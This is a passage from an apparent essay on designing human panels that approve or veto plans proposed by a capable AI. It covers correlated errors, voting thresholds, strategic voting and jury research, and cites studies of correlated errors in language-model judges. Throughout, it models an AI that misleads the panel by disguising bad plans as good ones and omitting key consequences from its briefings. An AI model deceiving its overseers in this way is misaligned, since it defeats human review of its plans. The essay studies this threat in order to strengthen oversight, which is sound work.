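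Members may also recognize most bad plans but miss a few especially deceptive ones. Their average accuracy then looks acceptable, but a larger panel catches more of the obvious plans and fewer of the deceptive ones.

### A model of shared errors

Condorcet's condition of independence is also hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot does not guarantee it. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room. When one person is wrong, such common causes usually make the others more likely to be wrong too.

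Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a standard statistical model to show what overlapping errors do to a committee. They apply it to AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people. For a bad plan, the model has four steps:

1. Draw a random number *W* from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It represents everything that affects all the members alike, such as how misleading their briefing is.
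2. For each member, draw a separate number *ε* from the same distribution. It represents whatever affects only her.
3. Give each member a score, *Z* = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × *ε*. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two members' scores.
4. Let the member approve the plan if her score is below −0.84. A standard normal number falls below −0.84 about 20% of the time, which matches her rate of approving bad plans.

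The square roots keep the variance of each score at 1, so each member misses 20% of bad plans whatever the value of ρ. A higher ρ makes members miss the same plans more often. If ρ is 0.5 and one member has approved a bad plan, a given colleague has a 44% chance of having approved it too, compared with 20% if their scores were independent.

In a very large panel, the members' separate numbers average out, but *W* does not, because everybody has the same *W*. Once √ρ × *W* falls below −0.84, each member is more likely than not to approve, and a large enough panel is then almost certain to do so. This sets a floor under the panel's error rate:

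Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

Here *p* is the probability that one member judges a bad plan correctly, Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is Φ(−0.84/0.71) = Φ(−1.19) ≈ 0.117, so about 12% of bad plans would pass however large the panel was.

The next table applies the model to panels of several sizes, always with members who individually miss 20% of bad plans.

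| Correlation between scores (ρ) | 3 members | 7 members | 25 members | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 13.0% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 14.0% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 17.0% | 15.4% | 14.3% | 13.9% |

If ρ is 0.5, seven members miss more bad plans than three independent members would. Adding eighteen more members lowers the share they miss only from 14.0% to 12.4%. Even if ρ is 0.2, a panel of unlimited size misses only slightly fewer bad plans than seven independent members would.

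Shared errors also increase false vetoes. The table below uses the 1,000 plans from the earlier example and assumes the same correlation for good and bad plans.

| Reviewer | Bad plans approved, of 100 | Good plans refused, of 900 | Share of approved plans that are bad | Harm of a miss, in false vetoes, for which the reviewer is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 20 | 90 | 2.4% | 1.1 to 40.5 |
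| Seven members, independent | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 0.03 to 269 |
| Seven members, ρ = 0.5 | 14 | 45 | 1.6% | 0.5 to 61 |
| Unlimited panel, ρ = 0.5 | 11.7 | 31 | 1.3% | 0.4 to 74 |

Seven members who share errors are still better than one. If approving a bad plan does 100 times as much harm as vetoing a good one, independent members would be well worth consulting. But if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, refusing every plan would be better at that ratio than relying on the panel, even if its size were unlimited.

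### How large the correlation is

Li and Hai measured the correlation among 28 language models. Each model voted four times to approve or reject each of 1,557 items with known answers, for a total of 174,384 votes. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for arithmetic errors in worked solutions, reviewed short computer programs, and separated true answers from common misconceptions.

For pairs of openly available models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with most pairs between about 0.24 and 0.85. For a model that is right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would leave 21% to 90% of its errors uncorrected even after a vote by a committee of unlimited size. When the researchers asked one model the same question several times, it nearly always repeated its mistakes, and the median correlation was 1.00.

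The researchers also compared committees of 3 models with committees of 25. The larger committees' losses were between 11% and 21% lower in three of the tasks and slightly higher in the arithmetic task, where many of the small models were close to guessing. The theory predicts roughly these results, both for shared errors and for members who lack competence.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the same problem as the number of independent votes a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For nine AI judges, *r* was 0.39, so their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Adding similar judges would not help much, because the formula never exceeds 1/*r*, here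 about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for judges who are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why repeated votes achieve so little. Small models estimated quantities to within a power of ten. On any one question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around its usual answer. But when one model's usual answer was too high, the others' tended to be too high as well, with a correlation of about 0.65 across questions. Averaging many answers removes the scatter but leaves the error the models share.

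None of these judges were people, and the tasks were much smaller than reviewing a plan for the world. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared human experts' forecasts with what later happened. Cooke describes the accuracy of their central forecasts as "modestly dependent", and found much less dependence in how often the true value fell within each expert's range. He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, which is a reason not to be reassured by a unanimous panel. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) notes that most mathematical methods of combining experts' judgements assume that the experts are independent.

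"Modestly dependent" does not correspond to a particular value of ρ. If ρ were about 0.2, a seven-member panel would miss 8.3% of bad plans, more than twice the rate for a panel of independent members but well below the 20% for one person. Human panels may well share fewer errors than language models do, but forecasters in an ordinary study do not usually depend on a single source that has an interest in their answers.

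### Why this panel would share errors

A final-approval panel depends on the AI for much of what it knows about the plan, because every member reads the AI's description of it. If that description omits the company that would end up controlling the world's grain, it omits it for all seven members. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the usual position in a courtroom and in many expert panels, where members share one body of evidence instead of each observing the facts separately. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead any added members too.

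When the AI makes half of its bad plans look like good ones, as in the earlier example, one member approves 55% of all bad plans. A majority of seven approves 51.5%, even if the members judge the description independently. The panel approves only 3.3% of the honestly described bad plans, but almost all of those made to look good. A larger panel could not bring the overall approval rate for bad plans below 50%.

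Members' backgrounds can have a similar effect. A panel of seven AI safety specialists may look only for the dangers their field has studied and overlook others, such as a plan's effect on the water supply. If the panel has only one specialist, the other members may copy her opinion on anything technical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a classic model of this, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. The group can then repeat the leader's errors even if everyone else could have judged better.

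By 2026, members would probably also consult AI advisers. Seven people who asked the same model would receive much the same advice, including the same mistakes. Giving each person a model from a different developer should help somewhat. But after adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family. If the members followed their advisers, and the correlation between advisers was 0.6, Li and Hai's average, the panel would miss 15.4% of bad plans, compared with 20% if all seven followed the same adviser.

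People outside the panel may find shared mistakes hard to detect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) observe in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous vote looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. They cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. If one persuasive briefing led all seven panel members to approve a plan, someone making this error would count their votes as seven separate reasons to go ahead.

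### When a smaller panel does better

In the one-factor model, a larger panel always helps a little if its members are individually competent. In other models of shared errors, adding members beyond the best size makes the panel worse.

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models a group of animals that chooses by majority between two options, such as two feeding sites. Each animal uses one of two cues. The animals sample the first cue independently of each other, while the second is the same for the whole group, like a landmark they can all see.

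Suppose each panel member tosses a coin to decide whether to rely on her own research or on the AI's briefing. Each source is right on 80% of bad plans, so each member wrongly approves 20% of them. When the briefing is accurate, she approves a bad plan only if she relied on her own research and got it wrong, which has a probability of 0.1. When the briefing is misleading, she approves if she trusted it or if she relied on her own research and got it wrong, which has a probability of 0.6.

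| Members | Bad plans approved when the briefing is accurate | Bad plans approved when it is misleading | Bad plans approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 71% | 14.4% |
| 25 | nearly 0% | 85% | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Five members are the best choice here. A panel of that size already catches nearly all the bad plans that come with accurate briefings, so adding members mainly makes it more certain to approve those with misleading briefings. A panel of unlimited size is wrong exactly when the briefing is wrong, even though half its members ignore the briefing. The same would be true if 60% ignored it. The 40% who trusted a misleading briefing would all approve the plan, and it would pass if another 10% of the panel approved it through their own mistakes, which is almost certain in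 a very large panel.

In this model, the advantage of small groups comes from chance. Even when the briefing is misleading, a majority of five people will sometimes have relied on their own research and got it right. That almost never happens in a huge group.

In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) reach a similar result without a shared cue. They suppose that a committee faces a mixture of easy and surprisingly hard questions. A moderate size is best, on average, when easy questions are more common and people's accuracy is further above one half on easy questions than it is below one half on hard ones. The table above meets these conditions, with an accuracy of 0.9 on four-fifths of the bad plans and 0.4 on the rest. The same calculation applies to a committee that votes only once, because its members don't know which type of plan they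 have been given.

In the lecture *Social learning strategies*, Galesic (2017) compared this pattern with studies of real judgements. Average individual accuracy was 0.88 on easy questions and 0.34 on hard ones in election forecasts, 0.81 and 0.41 in medicine, and 0.86 and 0.43 in economics. She concluded that five to nine people can do as well as a larger team, or better, where surprising mistakes are possible.

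There are two reasons to be careful with these results. In Kao and Couzin's second model, there is a single cue whose reliability rises and falls for the whole group at once, and the best group size is usually either one or unlimited. Moderate sizes are best only in a small range of cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups.

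The two sides differ over how difficulty varies. The theorem that larger panels do better requires that any accuracy below one half be no more common than the accuracy equally far above it. If people are right 40% of the time on some questions, they must be right 60% of the time on at least as many. In the briefing example, people are right 40% of the time on a fifth of bad plans and 60% of the time on none, so the requirement fails. Plans for the world could fit either pattern. A plan with a misleading briefing might be only slightly harder to judge than average or might fool nearly everyone, and nobody has a collection of such plans to test.

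Panel size matters less than either side's argument might suggest. In the example, every odd panel size from three to nine gives a miss rate between 14.3% and 15.2%. Seven independent members would have a miss rate of 3.3%.

### Six jurors or twelve

American courts have had to decide how small a criminal jury can be. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to use six jurors instead of the traditional twelve. The Court saw no discernible difference between the results of the two sizes. Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia*, it ruled that five jurors were too few. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion relied on newer research suggesting that smaller juries deliberate less effectively, reach less consistent verdicts and less often include members of minority groups. Much of that research compared six jurors with twelve, so it was also evidence against six-person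 juries, but the Court kept six as the minimum.

In 1997 Michael Saks and Mollie Marti published a meta-analysis of 17 studies that compared six-person and twelve-person juries. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, and more often failed to reach a verdict. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately. These findings don't establish how much more often the larger juries were right, because researchers rarely know whether a defendant was guilty.

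The finding about minority members is the most useful one for a final-approval panel, and arithmetic explains it. If one person in ten has the experience needed to spot a particular flaw, a randomly chosen group of six has a 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to 52% for seven people and 72% for twelve. Under majority rule, though, a member of a seven-person panel who spots the flaw still has to convince at least three others to block the plan.

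Jurors also hear the same witnesses, so going from six jurors to twelve adds people with different experience but no further evidence about what happened. A twelve-person panel reviewing an AI's plan would be in the same position if all its members read the same briefing.

### Making members' errors differ

The most direct remedy is to give members different evidence. In the example with the AI's briefing, half of the seven members on average rely on their own research, and the panel misses 14.4% of bad plans. It would miss 6.8% if three-quarters did so and 3.3% if all did, even though each member would be no more accurate than before. In Kao and Couzin's model, a very large panel becomes reliable only when more than 62.5% of its members use independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, so one or two dissenting researchers would not be enough.

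Panel members who met separately with the same AI could still share mistakes, because they would all depend on the information it selected for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better arrangement, in which several doctors each run their own test on the same patient. On the panel, one member might commission her own forecast of the plan's effect on food prices, while another asked engineers to examine its control systems. But nobody can test the future as a doctor tests a patient. Different forecasters may use the same economic data and theories, and some facts may be available only from the AI.

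It also makes sense to choose members who make different mistakes, even if they are somewhat less able. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), when a group averages numerical estimates, less expert but independent judges can outperform more expert judges who are not independent. The same can happen with votes. Seven independent members who each miss 30% of bad plans would together miss 12.6%, slightly less than the 14.0% missed by seven members who each miss only 20% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. But adding a member who is wrong more often than right would make the panel worse.

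People who seem different may still make the same mistakes. Li and Hai's models came from many developers and still had an average correlation near 0.6. Seven people from seven countries might likewise have attended similar universities and use the same AI adviser. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), an analysis of how organisations use automated evaluations, recommends examining where evaluations come from and how they depend on each other, instead of counting them. The panel's staff could similarly record which sources each member relied on before voting.

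AI advisers may share fewer errors if they reason before answering, but the evidence is mixed. When Li and Hai let eleven openly available models work step by step, the correlation on bad items fell by 0.19 for checking facts, 0.36 for reviewing code and 0.17 for spotting misconceptions. They found no clear change for eight leading commercial models. They could compare only a few pairs of those models, and the correlations for those pairs were already very high, at 0.90 for facts and 0.78 for misconceptions.

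Another proposal is to divide a group into smaller ones. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that this can help when members share a cue, because it makes a large group behave like a smaller one. The gain for a panel would be tiny. In the briefing example, nine members voting together miss 14.7% of bad plans, and they miss 14.5% if they split into three groups of three and the majority of groups decides.

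The organisers could check the panel for shared errors before any real vote by giving its members practice plans whose faults the organisers already know. Li and Hai used several hundred items per task, far more than people could review if each plan took days to read, but a shorter exercise could still expose a serious problem. Seven independent members with the accuracy assumed in the example would disagree on about 55% of plans, or roughly sixteen out of thirty. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of such disagreement a "dissent deficit". They caution that easy questions or differences in ability can also cause one, so the organisers would have to check whether the members were agreeing on the right answers. If the seven disagreed on only three of the thirty plans and unanimously approved several of the bad ones, adding more members like them would do little good.

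## Majority, unanimity and the single refusal

The organisers of a panel can change its error rates by changing how many approvals a plan needs. In the example panel of seven, majority rule requires four approvals, while the single-refusal rule requires all seven, so any one member can veto a plan. If the members judge independently, all seven approve a bad plan with probability 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, compared with 1 in 30 under majority rule. But all seven approve a good plan with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the panel refuses 52% of good plans, compared with 0.3% under majority rule.

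### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways to arrange a pair of fallible managers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both managers approve it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If each manager approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

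As a hierarchy, where both must accept a plan, two members of the example panel would accept 81% of good plans and 4% of bad ones. As a polyarchy, where either can accept it, they would accept 99% of good plans and 36% of bad ones. The two arrangements give different results only when the members disagree. Out of 1,000 plans, they would disagree about 162 good ones and 32 bad ones, so the hierarchy is better if a miss does more than about 5.1 times (162/32) as much harm as a false veto.

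A panel under the single-refusal rule passes the same plans as a hierarchy with seven levels, but the hierarchy can save work. The hierarchy's members review a plan one after another and stop at the first refusal, so a bad plan takes 1.25 reviews on average and a good one 5.2. This would be a large saving for a plan that takes months to study. The drawback is that each later member knows everyone before her approved.

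A polyarchy can also arise by accident, if developers can take a refused plan to another panel. A second panel can sometimes be useful, though. Sah and Stiglitz found that an organisation can screen projects better by combining the two forms, with several hierarchies that can each approve a project. Two independent seven-member panels, each under the single-refusal rule, would together refuse 27% of good plans instead of the 52% that one panel would refuse, and would still approve only about 1 bad plan in 39,000. The second panel would help much less if it read the same misleading briefing. The number of panels would also need a limit, as the number of resubmissions does.

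### Choosing the threshold

A panel can also require five or six approvals. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best threshold for a committee whose members are equally able, want the same thing and tell each other only whether they approve. Raising the threshold by one changes the outcome only for plans that get exactly the old number of approvals. The stricter rule is therefore better if those plans, taken together, would do more harm than good.

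For example, raising the threshold from six to seven stops the plans that exactly six members approve. The odds that such a plan is good are

(900/100) × (0.9/0.2)⁶ × (0.1/0.8) ≈ 9,300 to 1.

Each of the six approvals multiplies the initial odds of 9 to 1 by 4.5, and the one refusal divides them by 8, so requiring the seventh approval is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 9,300 times as harmful as a false veto. The next table gives the corresponding range for each threshold, with independent errors and with a correlation of 0.5 in the shared-error model.

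| Approvals needed | Bad plans approved (independent) | Good plans refused (independent) | Cost ratios at which this threshold is best (independent) | Bad plans approved (ρ = 0.5) | Good plans refused (ρ = 0.5) | Cost ratios at which this threshold is best (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.2 to 7.2 | 14.0% | 5.0% | 2.7 to 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.47% | 2.6% | 7.2 to 260 | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.7 to 18 |
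| 6 | 0.04% | 15% | 260 to 9,300 | 4.1% | 17% | 18 to 59 |
| 7 | 0.001% | 52% | 9,300 to 336,000 | 1.4% | 35% | 59 to 409 |

At still higher cost ratios, the best policy is to refuse every plan.

If the members' errors are independent, requiring five approvals is best across a wide range of views on how much worse a miss is than a false veto. The single-refusal rule suits only someone who thinks a miss is thousands of times worse. Shared errors make that rule far less protective, letting through about 1 bad plan in 70. Yet a miss no longer has to be nearly so much worse than a false veto for it to be the best of the four rules, because six approvals from people who make the same mistakes are weaker evidence that a plan is good. The rule also refuses about 35% of good plans, fewer than with independent errors, because the members' mistaken doubts tend to fall on the same plans.

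At a cost ratio of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, majority rule is worse than refusing every plan, but the single-refusal rule is better than both. Over 1,000 plans, a panel using the single-refusal rule approves 1.4 bad ones and refuses 311 good ones, for a loss of about 455 units, compared with 900 for refusing everything.

Li and Hai compared thresholds on their committees of language models, using half of the items to estimate the models' error rates and correlations and the other half to test the thresholds. The average loss fell by about 13% compared with majority rule when they chose the threshold by how often each kind of mistake occurred and how serious it was, treating errors as independent. Accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to 16%. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, which a panel's organisers could do before they know how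 much its members' errors overlap.

Sah and Stiglitz found that the best threshold rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of people added. At a cost ratio of 100 with independent errors, the best rule requires five approvals from a panel of seven, or sixteen from a panel of twenty-five. If a single refusal could block a plan, a panel of twenty-five would refuse 93% of good plans.

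No voting threshold helps much against a bad plan that looks exactly like a good one. If the AI disguises half of its bad plans this way, 5.4% of the plans that pass under majority rule are bad, compared with 5.3% under the single-refusal rule. The single-refusal rule stops about half of the disguised plans, but it also stops about half of the good ones.

### Why a doubter might approve

All these figures assume that each member votes for what she privately believes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that jurors who want the right verdict may have reason to vote against their private beliefs. Their argument applies to a panel if we replace "convict" with "approve" and an innocent defendant with a bad plan.

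Suppose a member of the example panel thinks a plan is bad. Under the single-refusal rule, her vote changes the outcome only if the other six approve, since any other refusal would block the plan anyway. She should therefore judge the plan as if all six had approved. If they voted on honest and independent judgements, the odds that the plan is good are 9,300 to 1, as calculated above, even after she counts her own doubt. She would do better to approve, unless she thinks a miss is more than 9,300 times as bad as a false veto.

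The other members can reason the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody could do better by changing only her own vote. In the example, members who think the plan is good always approve, and members who doubt it approve with some probability *s*. A member then approves a good plan with probability 0.9 + 0.1*s* and a bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false veto, a doubter is indifferent between her two votes when

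9 × ((0.9 + 0.1*s*)/(0.2 + 0.8*s*))⁶ × 1/8 = 10.

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.58, so doubters approve more often than not. The panel then approves 5.8% of bad plans and refuses 26% of good ones, and both rates are higher than under majority rule with honest voters.

Adding members makes the problem worse. At the same cost ratio, the panel approves 2.9% of bad plans with three members, 5.8% with seven and 7.5% with twenty-five. Each doubter has more reason to set her own judgement aside because more of the other members must approve before her vote matters.

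When misses are worse relative to false vetoes, doubters refuse more often, but they still weaken the rule. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false veto, doubters approve 30% of the time and the panel approves about 1 bad plan in 310. That rate is low, but it is 250 times the rate for honest voters under the same rule.

### Where the argument fails

The odds of 9,300 to 1 depend heavily on the six approvals being independent. If the members' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the odds are only 59 to 1. If the members judge independently but the AI describes half of its bad plans to look like good ones, the odds are 18 to 1. A doubter who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false veto should approve under the first assumption and refuse under the other two. She is unlikely to know which assumption is closest to the truth, and if a very capable AI wrote the plan, she has good reason to suspect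 that her colleagues have been misled together.

The argument also relies on the members being interchangeable. Suppose one of them is a water engineer who sees that the plan would poison an aquifer, while the other six know nothing about aquifers. Their approvals are no evidence against the flaw she has found, because they would have approved with or without it. If each of the six approves with probability 0.9 and the engineer refuses, the plan passes 98% of the time under majority rule and 89% of the time if it needs five approvals. It fails under the single-refusal rule. Sah and Stiglitz's calculation doesn't cover this case, because it gives every member the same chance of noticing each fault. The more a panel depends on specialists who each understand a different part of the plan, the stronger the case for letting one person stop it.

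A doubter may also regard a miss as more than 9,300 times as bad as a false alarm. That would be odd for most decisions, but less so for a plan whose harm could be permanent. If all the members think so, honest voting is an equilibrium up to a ratio of 336,000. Above that, even unanimous approval is too weak to justify going ahead.

### Experiments on strategic voting

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. Subjects in groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars they had been given. One held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each subject privately drew one ball, so voting by its colour would be right 70% of the time. The researchers varied whether the verdict that stood for conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group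 took a straw vote first.

Under unanimity without a straw vote, subjects whose own ball pointed to innocence still voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%. Contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

Part of the explanation is that requiring every member's vote magnifies a modest difference in behaviour. If 65% of doubters in a group of six vote to convict, each member votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.76, and all six do so 19% of the time. At the observed 48%, the probability for each member falls to 0.63, and all six vote to convict only 6.5% of the time. The subjects' individual votes therefore confirmed the theory's account, but they voted strategically too rarely to produce the bad verdicts it predicted.

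These subjects knew exactly how reliable each ball was. Panel members wouldn't know how reliable their colleagues were, so they might calculate less and vote more honestly. Or they might calculate less carefully and defer to six approvals that deserve little weight. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave groups of nine a similar problem, again with private information that was right 70% of the time. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with shared interests and in groups with conflicting ones. Some groups could exchange messages before voting. Without messages, the three rules led to significantly different results, in the direction the theory predicted. With messages, the differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule. People mostly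 told the truth about what they had seen. Nine people who pool such information honestly and follow the majority of it are right 90% of the time, so talking can help a group a lot under any voting rule.

### What communication changes

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997, revised 2000) had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. He added two features of real juries to the earlier models, communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. With either addition, he found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

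Communication helps because a doubter no longer has to imagine what the others think. Suppose all seven members agree that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false veto, and they hold a straw poll before the formal ballot. At that ratio, the best threshold in the table above is five approvals. If five members favour the plan in the straw poll, the two doubters see that the combined evidence supports it and vote for it. If only four favour it, everyone votes against. Nobody gains by misreporting her opinion, because everyone wants the decision that the honest reports support.

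The ballot is then always unanimous, but the panel behaves as if five approvals were enough. It approves 0.47% of bad plans, not the 1 in 78,000 that an organiser might have chosen the single-refusal rule to achieve. By the members' own standards this is still an improvement, because they refuse only 2.6% of good plans instead of 52%.

The organiser might therefore want to forbid discussion. Ali and Bohren, in *Should Straw Polls Be Banned?*, studied almost this situation, in which someone appoints a committee of experts who agree with each other but not with her. They found that she gains nothing from a ban if the decision depends on a fixed number of votes and the committee settles on the equilibrium it likes best. Experts who can't talk can still adjust how readily they approve. The organiser would do better to choose members who are as worried about a miss as she is.

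Honest communication also requires the members to want roughly the same thing. Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani (2004), in *Communication and Voting*, point out that a member who weighs the two errors differently from the others wants to share what she knows so that the group decides well, but also wants to slant it towards the outcome she prefers. A member who is unusually afraid of a miss might exaggerate her doubts in the straw poll, and one who is impatient for the plan's benefits might hide hers.

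In these cases, unanimity differs from other rules even after discussion. *Deliberative Voting* proves that, when members can communicate freely, all non-unanimous rules allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes, while unanimity allows a smaller set. If all seven members have agreed to approve a plan, no single member can change the result under a five-of-seven rule, but any one of them can block the plan under the single-refusal rule. This power protects against a bad agreement, but it also lets a member with unusual aims block a plan that everyone else rightly supports.

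### Hung juries and the legal case for unanimity

Jury unanimity differs from a single-refusal veto because of the mistrials in Coughlan's analysis. One juror who holds out does not acquit the defendant. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit (Povilonis, 2026). If the jurors disagree, the jury is hung and the prosecution can usually try the case again.

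A panel could copy this by sending a disputed plan to new panels until all seven members of one voted the same way. With honest, independent members, about 1 bad plan in 16,000 would eventually pass, and almost every good plan would. The typical good plan would need two panels and the typical bad one about five. But a bad plan that looked exactly like a good one would also pass almost every time, whereas the single-refusal rule would stop it about half the time. Repeating the vote would therefore help the AI if persuasive descriptions are the main danger.

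Unanimity in criminal trials is much older than any of these calculations. According to *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005), it was settled law by the second half of the fourteenth century, and by 2005 Louisiana and Oregon were the only American states that still allowed divided verdicts in felony trials. A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of a jury trial requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious crime, in state courts as well as federal ones.

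Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on the historical meaning of a jury trial and declined to weigh the practical advantages and disadvantages of unanimity, so his opinion is not evidence that unanimous juries make fewer mistakes. He did recount that delegates to Louisiana's 1898 constitutional convention adopted the state's rule so that ten white jurors could convict regardless of how Black jurors voted. A majority on a final-approval panel could likewise ignore the only member from a region that the plan would harm. The single-refusal rule prevents this whether or not she is better informed than the others.

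The law accepts a high rate of false acquittals because a wrongful conviction is a worse error. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If errors in the example panel are independent, that ten-to-one ratio would justify requiring five approvals out of seven rather than all seven.

### Secret and simultaneous ballots

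Organisers can make honest voting easier by having all the members vote at the same time and in secret. Nobody can then copy an earlier vote, and a lone doubter can stop the plan without the others knowing who she is. This helps most with the single-refusal rule, under which she would otherwise be publicly responsible for the outcome. (Discussion before the vote can still press her to conform.)

A secret, simultaneous ballot protects a panel member from pressure, but it does not remove her strategic reason to approve. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a result by Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another. The last voter can see that the other six have approved, while a voter in a secret ballot assumes they have because her vote matters only then. If the earlier votes were honest, both face the same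 odds.

The organisers can remove most of that incentive by choosing the right threshold. Suppose a plan needs five approvals from seven members, errors are independent, and the members consider approving a bad plan 100 times as harmful as refusing a good one. A member's vote then matters only if exactly four of the other six approve. In that case, the odds that the plan is good are about 7 to 1 if she doubts it and about 260 to 1 if she favours it. She should approve only if the odds exceed 100 to 1, so her honest vote is also her best vote. The same holds for any harm ratio between 7 and 260. Under the single-refusal rule, a doubter would face odds of 9,300 to 1 and have a strong reason to approve.

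If approving a bad plan is instead 100 times as harmful as refusing a good one, and the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, honest voting is best under the single-refusal rule, because a doubter whose six colleagues approve faces odds of only 59 to 1 that the plan is good. The practice plans with known faults could help the organisers decide which case applies. They could then explain the threshold to the members and ask each to record her own judgement, with a written reason, before she learns anyone else's. If the first secret ballot is also binding, nobody can later talk a doubter out of her refusal, but the panel also cannot correct a simple misunderstanding that led her to refuse a good plan.

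## What discussion does to a lone doubter

Panel members would normally discuss a plan before voting on it. By the time they vote, a member who alone doubted the plan may have changed her mind, or she may still doubt it but vote with the others anyway. In either case, the vote would not record her doubt.

As the odds for the example panel showed, a lone doubter is usually wrong even when the members share many errors, so the panel usually does better if she changes her mind. But discussion should sway mistaken doubters more readily than it sways the few who are right. Research on juries gives some idea of whether it does.

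### From the first ballot to the verdict

In their classic 1950s study of American juries, published as *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and worked out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The minority on that ballot won in only about one case in ten. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

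A 2001 review by Dennis Devine and colleagues, based mostly on mock juries, also found that the initial majority wins about 90% of the time. The best later evidence from real juries comes from *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (2002), a National Center for State Courts study of nearly 400 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report that 89 of these juries had a strong majority for conviction on the first ballot, and 11 of them acquitted. Of the 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, three convicted.

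If approving a plan is like convicting a defendant, a minority of doubters on a panel might win over a strong majority about one time in eight. A lone doubter would probably succeed less often, since many of the minorities behind that figure had more than one member.

These figures don't prove that majorities silence people, because strong evidence may convince ten jurors before the first ballot and the other two soon afterwards. But the figures may also leave out doubters who gave in before the first ballot, since about four in ten jurors in the NCSC study said that their jury first voted in the middle of its deliberations or later.

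A minority may have a better chance when it argues for caution. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed mock-jury studies in 1988 and found that two-thirds majorities for conviction won 67% of the time, while two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94% of the time. In their own experiment, this difference appeared when jurors had to find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side was more likely to be right. A panel's organisers could set a similar standard by telling members to refuse any plan they are not sure about, although this would also increase false vetoes.

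### Doubts that survive

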